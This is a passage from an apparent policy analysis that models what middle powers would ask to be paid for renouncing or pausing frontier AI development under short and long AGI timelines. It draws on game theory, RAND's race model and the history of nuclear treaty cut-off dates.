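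Much larger figures are possible. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a future in which American superintelligence lets the United States produce 99% of the world's output. Even 2% of today's world output for five years is more than $10 trillion. But Forethought advises middle powers against developing frontier AI themselves, because catching up seems very hard. It also thinks they could stay relevant with only access to frontier AI, because AI has to be combined with factories, expert knowledge and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States.

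Suppose reaching the frontier in time would be worth $5 trillion to a state, and a well-funded project would have a 50% chance of technical success. The expected benefit is then $2.5 trillion, or about nine months of France's economic output. This estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of four.

### The formula

The price of a permanent promise not to build frontier AI is

price = max(0, *S* × *Q* − *C*)

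Here *Q* is the weighted prize, *C* is the cost of the project, and *S* is the chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of the build time, *D*. If the state went ahead, it would pay *C* and get *Q* with probability *S*, so it would expect to gain *S* × *Q* − *C*. It gives up that expected gain by signing. If the expected gain is negative, the price is zero, because the state would not have started the project anyway.

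To calculate *S*, assume that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, given that it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it is still to come then halves every *m* years, where *m* is the median. It is a half after one median, a quarter after two and an eighth after three, which gives

*S* = 2<sup>−*D*/*m*</sup>

This calculation uses Leicht's estimate of $500 billion for the project's cost. Three build times cover most of the range: two years for a state very close to the frontier, four for a more typical near-frontier state, and 12 for a state far from the frontier, such as Vietnam. A median of two years until AGI represents short timelines and is the low end of the two to three years that Hassabis gave in October 2026. A median of 15 years represents long timelines and is close to Erdil's median of 2040.

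These numbers are illustrative and undiscounted, so a dollar in 12 years counts as much as a dollar now. Because Leicht's figure is for a coalition, the two-year state is best understood as a coalition that has already agreed to act, and its price as the total its members would ask for.

On short timelines, the state with a four-year build time has a one-in-four chance of finishing before AGI. Its expected prize is a quarter of $2.5 trillion, or $625 billion, which leaves $125 billion after subtracting the $500 billion cost. The far state has a one-in-64 chance, so its expected prize is $39 billion. The attempt is not worth $500 billion to that state, so it should ask nothing to forgo it.

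| Build time | Permanent promise, short timelines | Permanent promise, long timelines | Two-year halt, short timelines | Two-year halt, long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $750 billion | $1,779 billion | $375 billion | $157 billion |
| 4 years | $125 billion | $1,578 billion | $63 billion | $139 billion |
| 12 years | $0 | $936 billion | $0 | $83 billion |

Short timelines lower the price of a permanent promise to forgo frontier AI for every state, including those near the frontier. The far state's price falls from nearly a trillion dollars to nothing, which supports the claim that renunciation is almost free for distant states when AGI is near. If the prize is fixed, a shorter timeline can only lower the value of a permanent right to build, because every project has less time to finish.

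### Why a temporary halt is different

A state that promises to wait two years still has its option afterwards, provided AGI hasn't arrived in the meantime. The chance of that is 2<sup>−2/*m*</sup>. Because the yearly chance of AGI is constant, an option that survives the halt is worth as much as it was at the start. The state therefore loses only a fraction of the permanent price:

price of a two-year halt = (1 − 2<sup>−2/*m*</sup>) × permanent price

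That fraction is one half on short timelines and less than 9% on long ones. The state with a two-year build time would want $375 billion to wait if it expected AGI soon, more than twice what it would want if AGI were probably 15 years off. This is the model's clearest support for the idea that short timelines make near-frontier states harder to restrain.

The effect is narrower than usually stated. The four-year state's price for a two-year halt also falls on short timelines, from $139 billion to $63 billion, because waiting halves a chance that was already poor. A two-year halt is most expensive when the median timeline is slightly longer than the state's own build time. The price peaks at $400 billion for the two-year state, at a median of 2.7 years, at $227 billion for the four-year state, at 4.9 years, and at $83 billion for the far state, at nearly 14 years.

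With an assumed build time of four years, France's price for a two-year halt would roughly double, from $97 billion to $212 billion, if its median AGI forecast moved from 2050 to 2033. If the forecast then moved to late 2028, the price would drop to $63 billion. France's price for a permanent promise would fall at both steps, from $1,727 billion to $1,182 billion and then to $125 billion. News of faster progress could make France more reluctant to accept a pause but more willing to sell its right to frontier AI permanently.

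That result assumes the project would cost the same after the halt. If each six months of delay adds $100 billion, as Leicht guesses, the cost would reach $900 billion after two years. The two-year state would then want $575 billion for the halt on short timelines and $522 billion on long ones, so most of the difference between timelines disappears. The four-year state would want $504 billion on long timelines but only $125 billion on short ones, because on short timelines it would never start the more expensive project. Agreeing to a two-year halt would then mean giving up the project permanently.

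A negotiator could offset this by helping with the costs that the halt adds, for instance by letting the state reserve chips or build data centres while it waits. But a state that prepared during the halt would finish sooner afterwards, and a buyer worried about a new competitor may not want to pay for that.

### How far away is too far

A state's price is zero when its expected prize doesn't cover the cost of the project. At the boundary, *S* × *Q* equals *C*, so 2<sup>−*D*/*m*</sup> equals *C*/*Q*. Solving for the build time gives the zero-price distance:

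*D* = *m* × log<sub>2</sub>(*Q*/*C*)

The prize here is five times the cost, and the base-2 logarithm of five is about 2.32. A state's price is therefore zero if its build time is more than 2.32 times the median, which is 4.6 years under short timelines and 34.8 years under long ones.

On short timelines, that limit is stricter than the term "near-frontier" suggests. France, South Korea and the UK have a positive price only if things go fairly well. The UAE would just qualify at the most optimistic end of its range, and Saudi Arabia and Vietnam wouldn't qualify. On long timelines, all of these states have a positive price, except Vietnam if its build time is several times longer than ten years.

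Under the formula, a bigger prize also does little for a state far from the frontier, because each doubling of the prize extends the zero-price distance by only one median time to AGI. If that median is two years, a country that would need 12 years to reach the frontier has a positive price only if the prize is worth more than $32 trillion, about a quarter of annual world output. Cheaper AI development wouldn't be enough either unless the project cost less than $39 billion. The most direct way to a positive price would be to cut its build time to under 4.6 years, perhaps by joining a coalition that already had chips and staff.

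### If the prize grows as AGI gets closer

The calculations so far use the same prize for both timelines, which may be wrong. Fast progress might come with a large frontier premium, as in Chokepoint World. A government that learns AGI is two years away may also conclude that AGI will matter more than it had thought. Either would raise *Q*.

If *Q* is four times larger, at $10 trillion, the two-year state's permanent price on short timelines is $4,500 billion. That is six times the short-timeline price and two and a half times the long-timeline price it would ask with the smaller prize. The four-year state's price is $2,000 billion, also more than its long-timeline price. The far state's price is still zero, because the zero-price distance grows only to 8.6 years.

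The longer a state's build time, the more the prize must grow to offset a shorter timeline. For the permanent price to be the same on short timelines as on long ones, the prize must be 1.8 times larger for the two-year state, 3.3 times larger for the four-year state and about 37 times larger for the far state. It is therefore quite plausible that short timelines make a state two years from the frontier more expensive, but for a state four years away AI's value would have to rise much more, and far states stay cheap on either timeline.

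The prize may also be smaller on short timelines, if the danger grows along with the benefits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of whether superpowers race to superintelligence or accept a moratorium, finds that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest once the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. The same reasoning applies to a middle power. If its government thinks a successful programme would add five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe costing it $20 trillion, the prize shrinks by $1 trillion. On short timelines, the two-year state's permanent price then falls from $750 billion to $250 billion, and the four-year state's falls to zero.

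### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All prices are for a permanent promise on short timelines, except in the last row, where the state is unsure which timeline is right.

| Assumption changed | 2-year build | 4-year build | 12-year build |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $750 billion | $125 billion | $0 |
| The prize is four times larger | $4,500 billion | $2,000 billion | $0 |
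| The project costs twice as much | $250 billion | $0 | $0 |
| The state could get half the prize without building | $125 billion | $0 | $0 |
| The state stops spending if AGI arrives first | $889 billion | $354 billion | $0 |
| Latecomers still get 30% of the prize | $1,125 billion | $688 billion | $277 billion |
| The window stays open for ten years after AGI | $2,000 billion | $2,000 billion | $750 billion |
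| Even odds of short and long timelines | $1,265 billion | $852 billion | $237 billion |

The far state's price is zero for a project of any reasonable size or cost. It becomes positive only if finishing late still brings some benefit or if the timeline is uncertain.

#### A window that stays open after AGI

The formula assumes that followers can no longer catch up once AGI arrives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* supports this only if advanced models can speed up AI development enough for systems to improve themselves rapidly. If Erdil is right that the leader would still need time to pull away, followers may have years left to catch up after AGI.

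If the window stays open for *w* years after AGI, a state succeeds if it finishes no later than *w* years after AGI arrives. This effectively shortens its build time by *w* years and lengthens the zero-price distance by the same amount. When *w* is ten, the zero-price distance on short timelines is 14.6 years. The far state then has an even chance of success and a price of $750 billion, as the two-year state did before. The claim that far states can be recruited for nothing may depend more on how long the window stays open than on any other assumption. A negotiator who relies on that claim must believe both that AGI is close and that the leader will pull away quickly once it arrives.

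#### Sharing the prize

A state that finishes second may still get part of the prize, and the effect on its price depends on who can share. If only states with their own programmes can, a late programme is worth more, so the price rises. On short timelines, the far state would ask for payment only if second place were worth at least 19% of the full prize. At 30%, it would ask for $277 billion.

If a state can get its share by importing AI or downloading open models, it doesn't need a programme, so the price of restraint falls. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect this. On short timelines, the price reaches zero once the two-year state could get 60% of the prize without building, or the four-year state 20%. On long timelines, the shares are about 78% and 76%. A guarantee of access could lower the price in the same way if the state trusted it, and would make the most difference to a state that already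 had a slim chance of success.

In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht seems unsure what second place would be worth. He doubts that a few months' lead in research would matter much while a new product takes 24 months to come off the production line. But if AI also speeds up factories and testing, the leader could start each round of improvement a few months earlier, use the results in the next round and patent discoveries before its rivals made them. He thinks this could become a substantial advantage if the world moves fast enough. In that case, second place would be worth a good deal in the next few years but much less after AGI, and the formula uses the value after AGI.

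#### The shape of the timeline

A median timeline alone isn't enough to price a promise. Suppose a government thinks the short and long timelines are equally likely to be right. Its overall median is 4.7 years, it would put the far state's chance of finishing in time at nearly 30%, and it would ask $237 billion for that state's permanent promise. A government with the same median but a constant yearly chance of AGI would put the far state's chance at only 17%, so it would ask nothing.

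The difference comes from the chance that AGI takes much longer than expected. A constant yearly chance of arrival with a two-year median makes a long delay very unlikely, and few forecasters are that confident. Those who expect AGI by 2028 often add that if it doesn't come by then, progress may slow and it could take a long time. A negotiator should therefore ask a far state for its probability that AGI won't have arrived by the end of the state's build time. That probability replaces *S* in the formula, and the price is positive if the probability is above 20%.

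#### Costs, discounting and changes of plan

The formula counts the full $500 billion as spent even if AGI arrives halfway through construction, but a government that noticed in time could cancel and save the rest. If it spends evenly over the build time and stops on the day AGI arrives, its expected spending on short timelines is $361 billion for a two-year project and $271 billion for a four-year one. Allowing for cancellation nearly triples the four-year state's price, from $125 billion to $354 billion, and raises the distance from AGI at which the price reaches zero to 7.7 years. The real figure is probably between the two estimates, since governments rarely cancel large projects promptly and can't resell old chips at full price.

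Discounting works in the other direction and mainly affects far states. At 3% a year, a prize that arrives in 12 years loses about 30% of its value. On long timelines, the same rate would cut the far state's permanent price from $936 billion to about $507 billion, but would cut the two-year state's only from $1,779 billion to $1,648 billion.

A price of zero also assumes that the prospects of a state far from building frontier AI won't change. A cheaper method or richer partners might later make its right to build worth something. On short timelines, there is so little time for this to happen that the extra value must be tiny. On long timelines, it could be substantial, so the price in the table is best treated as a minimum.

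#### If the leaders stop too

All these prices assume that the leaders keep going whether or not the state signs. If the leaders halt as well, the price depends on what would happen if the state refused. Suppose every state stops for two years, AGI comes no closer in that time, and costs don't rise. When the halt ends, the two-year state's option is still worth $750 billion. If its refusal would have prevented the halt, it has lost nothing by signing.

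If the halt would have gone ahead without it, the state could have used those two years to reach the frontier while nobody else advanced. Its success would then depend only on the technical odds, so its right to build would be worth $2,000 billion instead of $750 billion. It would want up to $1,250 billion to join, and the four-year state would want up to $625 billion. Both figures assume that outsiders could still buy chips. An agreement that denied them chips would reduce the price.

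The far state would ask for no payment in either case, because a two-year halt by the others would raise its chance of finishing in time only from one in 64 to one in 32. The halt would have to last more than about seven years before its promise to join was worth any money. If the halt were permanent and the others were sure to keep it, AGI would never arrive to close the window, so *S* would be one for every state and the price of joining would be $2,000 billion whether the state was two years from the frontier or 12.

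## Testing whether a near-frontier state has a now-or-never reason to race

The price formula compares starting a frontier programme today with never starting one. Governments can usually also wait a year or two and decide when they know more. A state that does best by waiting would still want payment for promising never to start, but it has no reason to race and would accept a small payment for a short pause.

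### Why waiting usually pays

An investor who can't get the money back often has good reason to delay. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) illustrates this idea, now part of real-options theory, with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. The interest rate is 10%.

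If the firm builds today, it spends $800 for expected income worth $1,100, an expected gain of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected gain is $386 in today's money. The firm should therefore wait, because waiting saves it from spending $800 on a factory that may turn out to be worth $550.

If the firm had to build today or never, it should build. It could face that choice if a competitor were about to enter a market with room for only one factory. Even a 23% chance of losing the market during the year would be enough to make building today better than waiting.

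A frontier AI programme resembles the factory because chips lose most of their value within a few years and a government can't recover what it pays researchers. A government that waited could also learn, for example, whether American suppliers cut off allied countries again and whether open models keep up.

The next table shows the estimated value of that knowledge. It uses the same $500 billion cost, build times and timelines as the price calculations, but splits the weighted prize of $2.5 trillion into two equally likely cases. The weighted prize is $5 trillion if foreign suppliers prove unreliable and zero if they prove reliable. The government learns which case it is in after a year, and builds only if suppliers are unreliable.

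| State and timeline | Start now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2-year build, short timelines | $750 billion | $707 billion |
| 4-year build, short timelines | $125 billion | $265 billion |
| 2-year build, long timelines | $1,779 billion | $1,938 billion |
| 4-year build, long timelines | $1,578 billion | $1,746 billion |

With these numbers, only the two-year state on short timelines should start now, and the margin is small. The two-year state should start now if its median estimate for AGI is between about 1.3 and 3.7 years away, and wait otherwise. The four-year state should wait whatever its timeline. On short timelines, its chance of finishing before AGI is so low that it should spend the money only once it knows the prize is large.

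Delay would probably also make the project more expensive. If a six-month delay adds $100 billion, as Leicht guesses, the value of waiting on short timelines falls to $636 billion for the two-year state and $194 billion for the four-year state. The four-year state would still be better off waiting. The result depends more on how much a government would learn during the year. If it learned nothing, waiting would be worth only $530 billion to the two-year state and $88 billion to the four-year state, and both would be better off starting now.

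### When a rival's move makes waiting costly

A rival can remove the benefit of waiting even if AGI is far away. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, study two firms choosing when to adopt a new technology. Suppose both would do best to adopt in year five, but whoever goes first gains at the other's expense. Each then has a reason to adopt slightly before the other, which moves the date to year four, then year three, and so on, until going first is worth no more than following. If the gain from going first is small enough, however, both firms can wait and adopt together at the later date.

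The same thing could happen between two states equally close to the frontier. The payoffs below are made-up figures in billions of dollars, with the first state's payoff listed first.

| | Second state waits | Second state starts |
|---|---|---|
| First state waits | 700, 700 | 100, 900 |
| First state starts | 900, 100 | 300, 300 |

Each state does better by starting, whatever the other does. So both start and get 300 each, although each would get 700 if both waited. Suppose instead that the starter's methods spread quickly, so that a state that starts alone gets 600 and the one that waits gets 400. Each state then does better by waiting, whatever the other does. If the lone starter gets 600 but the other still gets only 100, each state should do whatever it expects the other to do, and a credible promise to wait could keep both out of the race.

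Uncertainty about AGI is normally a reason to wait, but it has less influence when a rival is ready to move. *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption* (Mason and Weeds, 2009) shows that the return a lone investor requires before investing rises without limit as uncertainty grows. If the investor fears that a rival will go first, the required return rises only up to a point, and in some cases greater uncertainty makes the investor move sooner.

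A state well behind the leader is in a different position. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues consider a race in which both firms would lose money if neither dropped out. They find that even a follower with almost as good a chance of winning as the leader should quit unless it has some hope of becoming the favourite. It might do so by completing a separate stage of the research first, or by making progress that the leader notices only after a delay.

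France is unlikely to become the favourite in a race against OpenAI or Anthropic unless a new approach to AI erases their lead. If only the winner benefited, France should not race. The case for moving early is stronger when near-frontier states compete with each other, perhaps for scarce chips and experienced researchers, or for a privileged place in an agreement.

### The conditions for a real now-or-never incentive

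A government has a now-or-never reason to start if its programme is worth more than it costs and waiting would forfeit most of that value. Four things must all be true:

- The state can finish before AGI if it starts now, but probably couldn't if it waited.
- Arriving second, or importing AI, is much worse than having frontier AI of its own.
- Foreign companies keep supplying chips, and the AI models that the project's engineers use, until the work is finished.
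- The risk that the project fails or produces an unsafe system doesn't outweigh the prize.

In the price calculations, good access to imports can make the second condition fail. On short timelines, the third condition fails for the two-year state if it expects more than a 60% chance of a cut-off that ruins the project. For the four-year state, the threshold is 20%. Both thresholds assume that the state has already spent the whole $500 billion when the cut-off happens.

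Suppose again that a catastrophe would cost the state $20 trillion. If a successful programme raised the chance of one by 7.5 percentage points, the two-year state's expected gain from racing would fall to zero. For the four-year state, 2.5 points would be enough. Smaller risks also add up: with a 20% chance of a cut-off and 2.5 points of added catastrophe risk, the two-year state's expected gain would fall from $750 billion to $300 billion, and the four-year state would expect to lose $100 billion.

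The conditions also affect one another. A government that rushed to beat a treaty would give Washington a reason to stop chip deliveries to it, and a rushed project would probably take less care over safety. So the states with the strongest reason to hurry may also face the greatest risk of failure. A government could misjudge each condition in either direction, and it would start a race if it believed all four held, even if it was wrong.

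### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, models the choice between speed and safety. Two equal countries, such as the United States and China, each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*, from using it. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost, *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

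Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It is therefore worth racing, whatever the other country does, if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so the gain from racing is 2. If *c* is 1, both countries race and each can expect 5, compared with 6 if both had kept to the normal pace. If *c* is 3, neither wants to race first, but each wants to race if it expects the other to, because the shared danger will then exist anyway. Abraham and colleagues conclude that agreement is possible in that case if the countries can verify each other's restraint.

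A second version of the model brings in timelines. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. A country earns *C* if both develop at the normal pace and *F* if it alone accelerates. If the countries choose a pace and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

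With one-year rounds and *c* equal to 1, restraint has to earn at least 0.41 more a year than racing if the median AGI timeline is two years, but only 0.05 more if it is 15 years. Short timelines therefore make restraint harder when the prize outweighs the danger. If *c* is 3, they make it easier, because restraint is stable even if racing earns up to 0.41 more a year, compared with 0.05 on the long timeline. The nearer AGI is, the less the income before it arrives matters, and the more the choice depends on whether the prize or the danger is larger.

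This result weakens the general claim that short timelines push states towards racing, but the model needs changes before it fits a middle power, because it assumes equal countries and leaves out the cost of the programme. If the United States and China are already racing, the model implies that France should race too, since the danger exists whether or not France joins. But if a $500 billion programme gave France a 5% chance of being first, and first place were worth $5 trillion more than second, the expected gain would be $250 billion, half the cost. And if France's entry would cause an American-Chinese halt to collapse, France would have to count the full danger against its programme.

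Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out unequal payoffs and the possibility that followers benefit from the leader's work. They also assume that both countries have the same information, which governments rarely do. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. An exaggerated report of a neighbour's progress could therefore lead a state to start a programme that it would not have started with accurate information.

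### The NPT's cut-off date

Agreements can themselves create now-or-never incentives by setting a date after which an opportunity disappears. The NPT gives the status of nuclear-weapon state only to countries that had tested before 1 January 1967, but this definition came too late for any government to rush to meet the date. *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev 1999), written by a former Soviet diplomat, traces the definition to a joint American-Soviet draft of 24 August 1967, almost eight months after the cutoff.

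India was the country most likely to have done so. In 1966 an American cable estimated that India could probably have a nuclear device ready to test within a year of deciding to (Fair 2005, *Learning to Think the Unthinkable*). India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested a bomb in 1964.

Kumar leaves open why India didn't test before 1967, asking whether its leaders misjudged the treaty or hoped for a more balanced one. Domestic events may explain much of the delay. The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, and the head of the nuclear programme, Homi Bhabha, both died in January 1966. The Centre for Air Power Studies (2023), an Indian think tank, says the programme then slowed and the new prime minister, Indira Gandhi, sought nuclear guarantees from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. India was also dealing with a drought and a balance of payments crisis.

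The cut-off did affect whether India would sign, and Raina (2022) calls it India's major objection to the treaty. But documents in *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, show that the government also wanted to keep its nuclear option open and had decided against the treaty before the joint draft reached the United Nations in 1968. So India would probably have stayed out even if the cut-off had been later. Its first nuclear test, in 1974, broke no promise under the NPT because it had refused to sign.

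### France, China and the test ban

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is better evidence because governments could anticipate it. The treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996 after more than two years of negotiation.

France had suspended its nuclear tests in April 1992. In June 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced what he called the "last series of tests". The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that a panel of military experts had told Chirac that France needed more data before simulations could replace explosions. France's ambassador to Britain wrote in The Independent that the most heavily armed powers could already maintain their weapons without testing, and that France would be able to after this series. The ambassador added that France intended to sign the test ban in autumn 1996.

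The deadline clearly influenced the timing. Another article in The Independent said that France had been late to realise that a ban was possible and feared falling behind technically. It also said that France wanted to demonstrate its independence, a motive unrelated to the deadline.

Chirac also did not have to choose between testing and losing the weapons. His predecessor, François Mitterrand, had proposed a $2 billion simulation programme to replace underground tests, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *France's Finger on Button To Resume Nuclear Testing*. Chirac had opposed the test ban since at least 1992. A president with Mitterrand's views would probably not have tested under the same deadline.

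France stopped after six of the eight planned explosions. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits* reported that strategic analysts thought the political damage had almost certainly outweighed the military gain. But France did sign the treaty, and the final series may have made that easier for Chirac.

China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996, less than two months before the treaty opened for signature, and then announced a moratorium. The timing suggests it wanted to finish testing before the ban. But the Chinese government has said little about how it made the decision, and it might have tested in those years anyway to modernise its warheads. The evidence for a deadline effect is therefore weaker than in the French case, where officials publicly explained why they needed the tests.

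### India's closing window

India is the hardest case to interpret because its scientists had wanted more tests since 1974, when the first one gave disappointing results. Fair describes four occasions before the May 1998 tests when governments considered testing but held back.

| Date | Prime minister | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–83 | Indira Gandhi | Approved a test and changed her mind within 24 hours |
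| 1995 | P. V. Narasimha Rao | Prepared the test site, then held back under American pressure |
| 1996 | Atal Bihari Vajpayee | Approved tests but postponed them until a confidence vote, which he lost |
| 1997 | I. K. Gujral | Declined the scientists' request |
| 1998 | Atal Bihari Vajpayee | Tested |

Fair argues that the NPT and the test ban treaty made it riskier for India to delay nuclear testing. In 1995 the parties to the NPT extended it indefinitely, and India expected the test ban to take effect soon. Many Indian scientists and defence officials believed that their chance to test was "quickly slamming shut". Sanctions would also hurt more as India's economy became more open to trade. Indian officials came to see the conference due to review the test ban in September 1999 as a deadline. American officials didn't take this seriously.

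India prepared or considered tests every year from 1995 to 1998, and that clustering fits this account. In 1996 the scientists placed at least one explosive in a shaft while Vajpayee's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) was still trying to form a government. But Rao and Gujral faced much the same deadline and didn't test. The BJP had promised to make India openly nuclear, approved tests almost as soon as it took office in 1996, and carried them out when it returned to power. Fair raises the possibility that another government would have tested too, but can't show that it would have.

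*Beyond Carrots and Sticks* offers a different explanation, based on status. It argues that India turned against the test ban because the NPT's double standard offended its ambitions, and that material interests don't explain the change. Krepon (2008), in *The 1998 Indian and Pakistani Nuclear Tests*, notes that India had signalled its intentions by leaving the final stage of the test-ban talks two years before the tests. India publicly complained that the nuclear powers refused to commit to a timetable for disarmament.

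The deadline probably strengthened the case for testing, but the 1998 election did more to determine when India tested. Indian officials acted on an expectation that turned out to be wrong, since the US Senate rejected the test ban in October 1999 and the treaty has never entered into force.

### How a cut-off could start an AI race

France, China and India could all test a nuclear weapon within months of deciding to, and none of them began a nuclear programme because a ban was coming. An AI agreement that announced a future cut-off would probably have a similar effect, speeding up states already near the frontier without changing what the others do.

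The number of states with a now-or-never reason to race depends on how much notice they get. If an agreement let any country that reached the frontier within a year keep developing frontier AI, almost no middle power could qualify, given the build times estimated earlier. With three years' notice, France, South Korea and the UK might try if they believed the optimistic end of their build-time estimates. With five, the UAE and Saudi Arabia might too. Offering a long transition as a courtesy could therefore cause the race that negotiators wanted to prevent.

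The definition of the line matters just as much. Negotiators might grant the privilege to any country that had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. About 40,000 H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, could do that in ten weeks. The 35,000 newer and faster chips that Washington authorised the Emirati company G42 to buy in 2025 would need less time. The UAE could then qualify years before it could match the best models, by training one very large model for which there was little demand. Similarly, India's 1974 nuclear test proved that a device worked but did not give the country a reliable weapon.

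A state might also rush to buy chips or begin construction before the rules took effect, hoping to keep whatever it already had. This could be worth doing even if the state couldn't cross the line in time, because a half-built data centre would give it something to bargain with and let it finish building sooner if the agreement later collapsed.

### Removing the incentive to beat the deadline

The simplest remedy is to choose a date that has already passed, as the negotiators of the NPT did, so that no government can start a programme to meet it. But the date has to fall before governments begin to expect an agreement, because a state that expects one can start early.

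Retroactive dates also create serious political problems. In 1966 India could have built a bomb but hadn't, and the treaty then put it in the same class as countries that had never been able to build one. In 1967, according to The Wire, India's ambassador compared the emerging rules to apartheid. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* quotes a State Department report on objections by Italy, an American ally, to "second-class status". A government that held back from frontier AI out of caution would have the same complaint, and others might conclude that it is safer to cross the line early with the next technology.

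Checking which states qualify would also be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Seismographs can detect most nuclear explosions, but the evidence of a training run is inside a data centre. A state could claim to have trained a qualifying model before the date and produce records to match. Inspectors would have to judge the claim, and companies would be reluctant to open their files. A list naming the qualifying states would avoid this dispute, though it would make the inequality even more obvious.

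Negotiators could avoid creating a privileged status for states to race for by requiring everyone to stop, as the MIRI draft does. A state could still gain by training a powerful model just before the halt, unless the agreement restricted the use of existing models. Stopping everyone is also much harder to negotiate, because the leaders would have to give up the most.

A freeze during the talks might prevent a last-minute rush, but a voluntary one can be weak. Mitterrand suspended French nuclear testing, and his successor resumed it. A freeze on chip deliveries would be easier to enforce, since suppliers could stop shipping, but states outside the talks would see it as a punishment for something they hadn't done.

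Even a well-chosen date doesn't stop a state from getting close to the prohibited capability. As the NPT neared approval, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", then withdraw and acquire weapons quickly. A state that had renounced frontier AI could likewise prepare by building data centres for permitted work. The limits would have to cover some of that preparation, so the state would have to give up more of its ordinary AI industry.

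A fixed-term agreement would weaken the now-or-never argument by preserving the state's option to build frontier AI later. In 1965 Italy proposed that states without nuclear weapons renounce them only for a set period, while the nuclear powers negotiated. Non-aligned countries objected that this still imposed duties on one side only. The final treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. Their 1995 decision to make it permanent was one of the events that convinced many Indian officials that time was running out. A temporary AI agreement could face the same problem at renewal, when a near-frontier state would have had years to prepare.

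## Comparing the estimate with what the UK, France and the Gulf states do

A government that believed it had to reach the frontier now or never would already be spending heavily, or at least signing contracts for chips and power on a scale similar to Leicht's $500 billion plan, which works out at $125 billion a year. By early December 2026, none of the UK, France, the UAE or Saudi Arabia had announced a national frontier project of that size. This counts against the claim that short timelines are pushing near-frontier states to race, but it doesn't show why they are holding back.

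### What the four states are paying for

Britain's Autumn Budget in October 2026 included more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). That is about $900 million, or less than 0.2% of the cost of Leicht's project. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) aims to spread the benefits of AI to "every postcode", help British AI firms grow and protect the country from threats, but does not include a British frontier model among its aims.

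*Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) lists more money for safety than for companies. The items include £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute and a further £60 million for the UK Sovereign AI Fund. The fund has £500 million and usually invests £1 million to £10 million in a start-up. An investment of £10 million would pay about two of the senior researchers in Leicht's budget for a year.

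The fund also offers companies up to a million GPU hours, equivalent to running about 114 AI chips for a year. Training Grok 4 would have taken roughly 350 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H100. In November the fund backed Fractile, which designs AI chips, and Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems, according to the Cabinet Office press releases *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) and *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026). The government had already opened a £100 million competition for AI in public services in August. Together these programmes look like a plan to test AI well, use it widely and own parts of the industry around it.

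France has bigger ambitions. The €109 billion that Macron announced in 2025 is nearly a quarter of what Leicht's project would cost, but most of it is private money for data centres. Leicht's figures imply that AI data centres cost about $50 billion per gigawatt, so the full 3-gigawatt Campus AI would cost around $150 billion. France could therefore end up with frontier-scale data centres. But the investors will want paying customers, and Mistral has priority access to the site, not exclusive use of it.

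France's newest commitment of public resources is to the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research lab it launched on 2 December with Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The lab will publish its work openly. It will start with more than €1 billion, according to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million of that over five years. That €800 million would pay for 20 to 35 senior researchers at the salaries Leicht assumes, if the lab spent it on nothing else, compared with the 150 that Leicht's project would need.

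The seven governments also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year, enough to run about 11,400 chips continuously. If those were H100s, matching the training run for Grok 4 would take the lab's whole allocation for three and a half years. But the founders do not intend to copy the leading labs. They describe the lab's field as "beyond large language models" and its projects as too long-term for venture capital.

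The Gulf states are probably the only ones in this group for which money is not the main obstacle. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds manage well over $1 trillion, and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund roughly $900 billion. Neither could spend all of that on AI, but either could pay for a large share of a frontier project without asking taxpayers. They have mostly chosen to host data centres and invest in other people's companies. Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI is to help operate, would cost about $50 billion at Leicht's prices. Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, said at its launch in 2025 that it wanted 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, which would cost about $100 billion.

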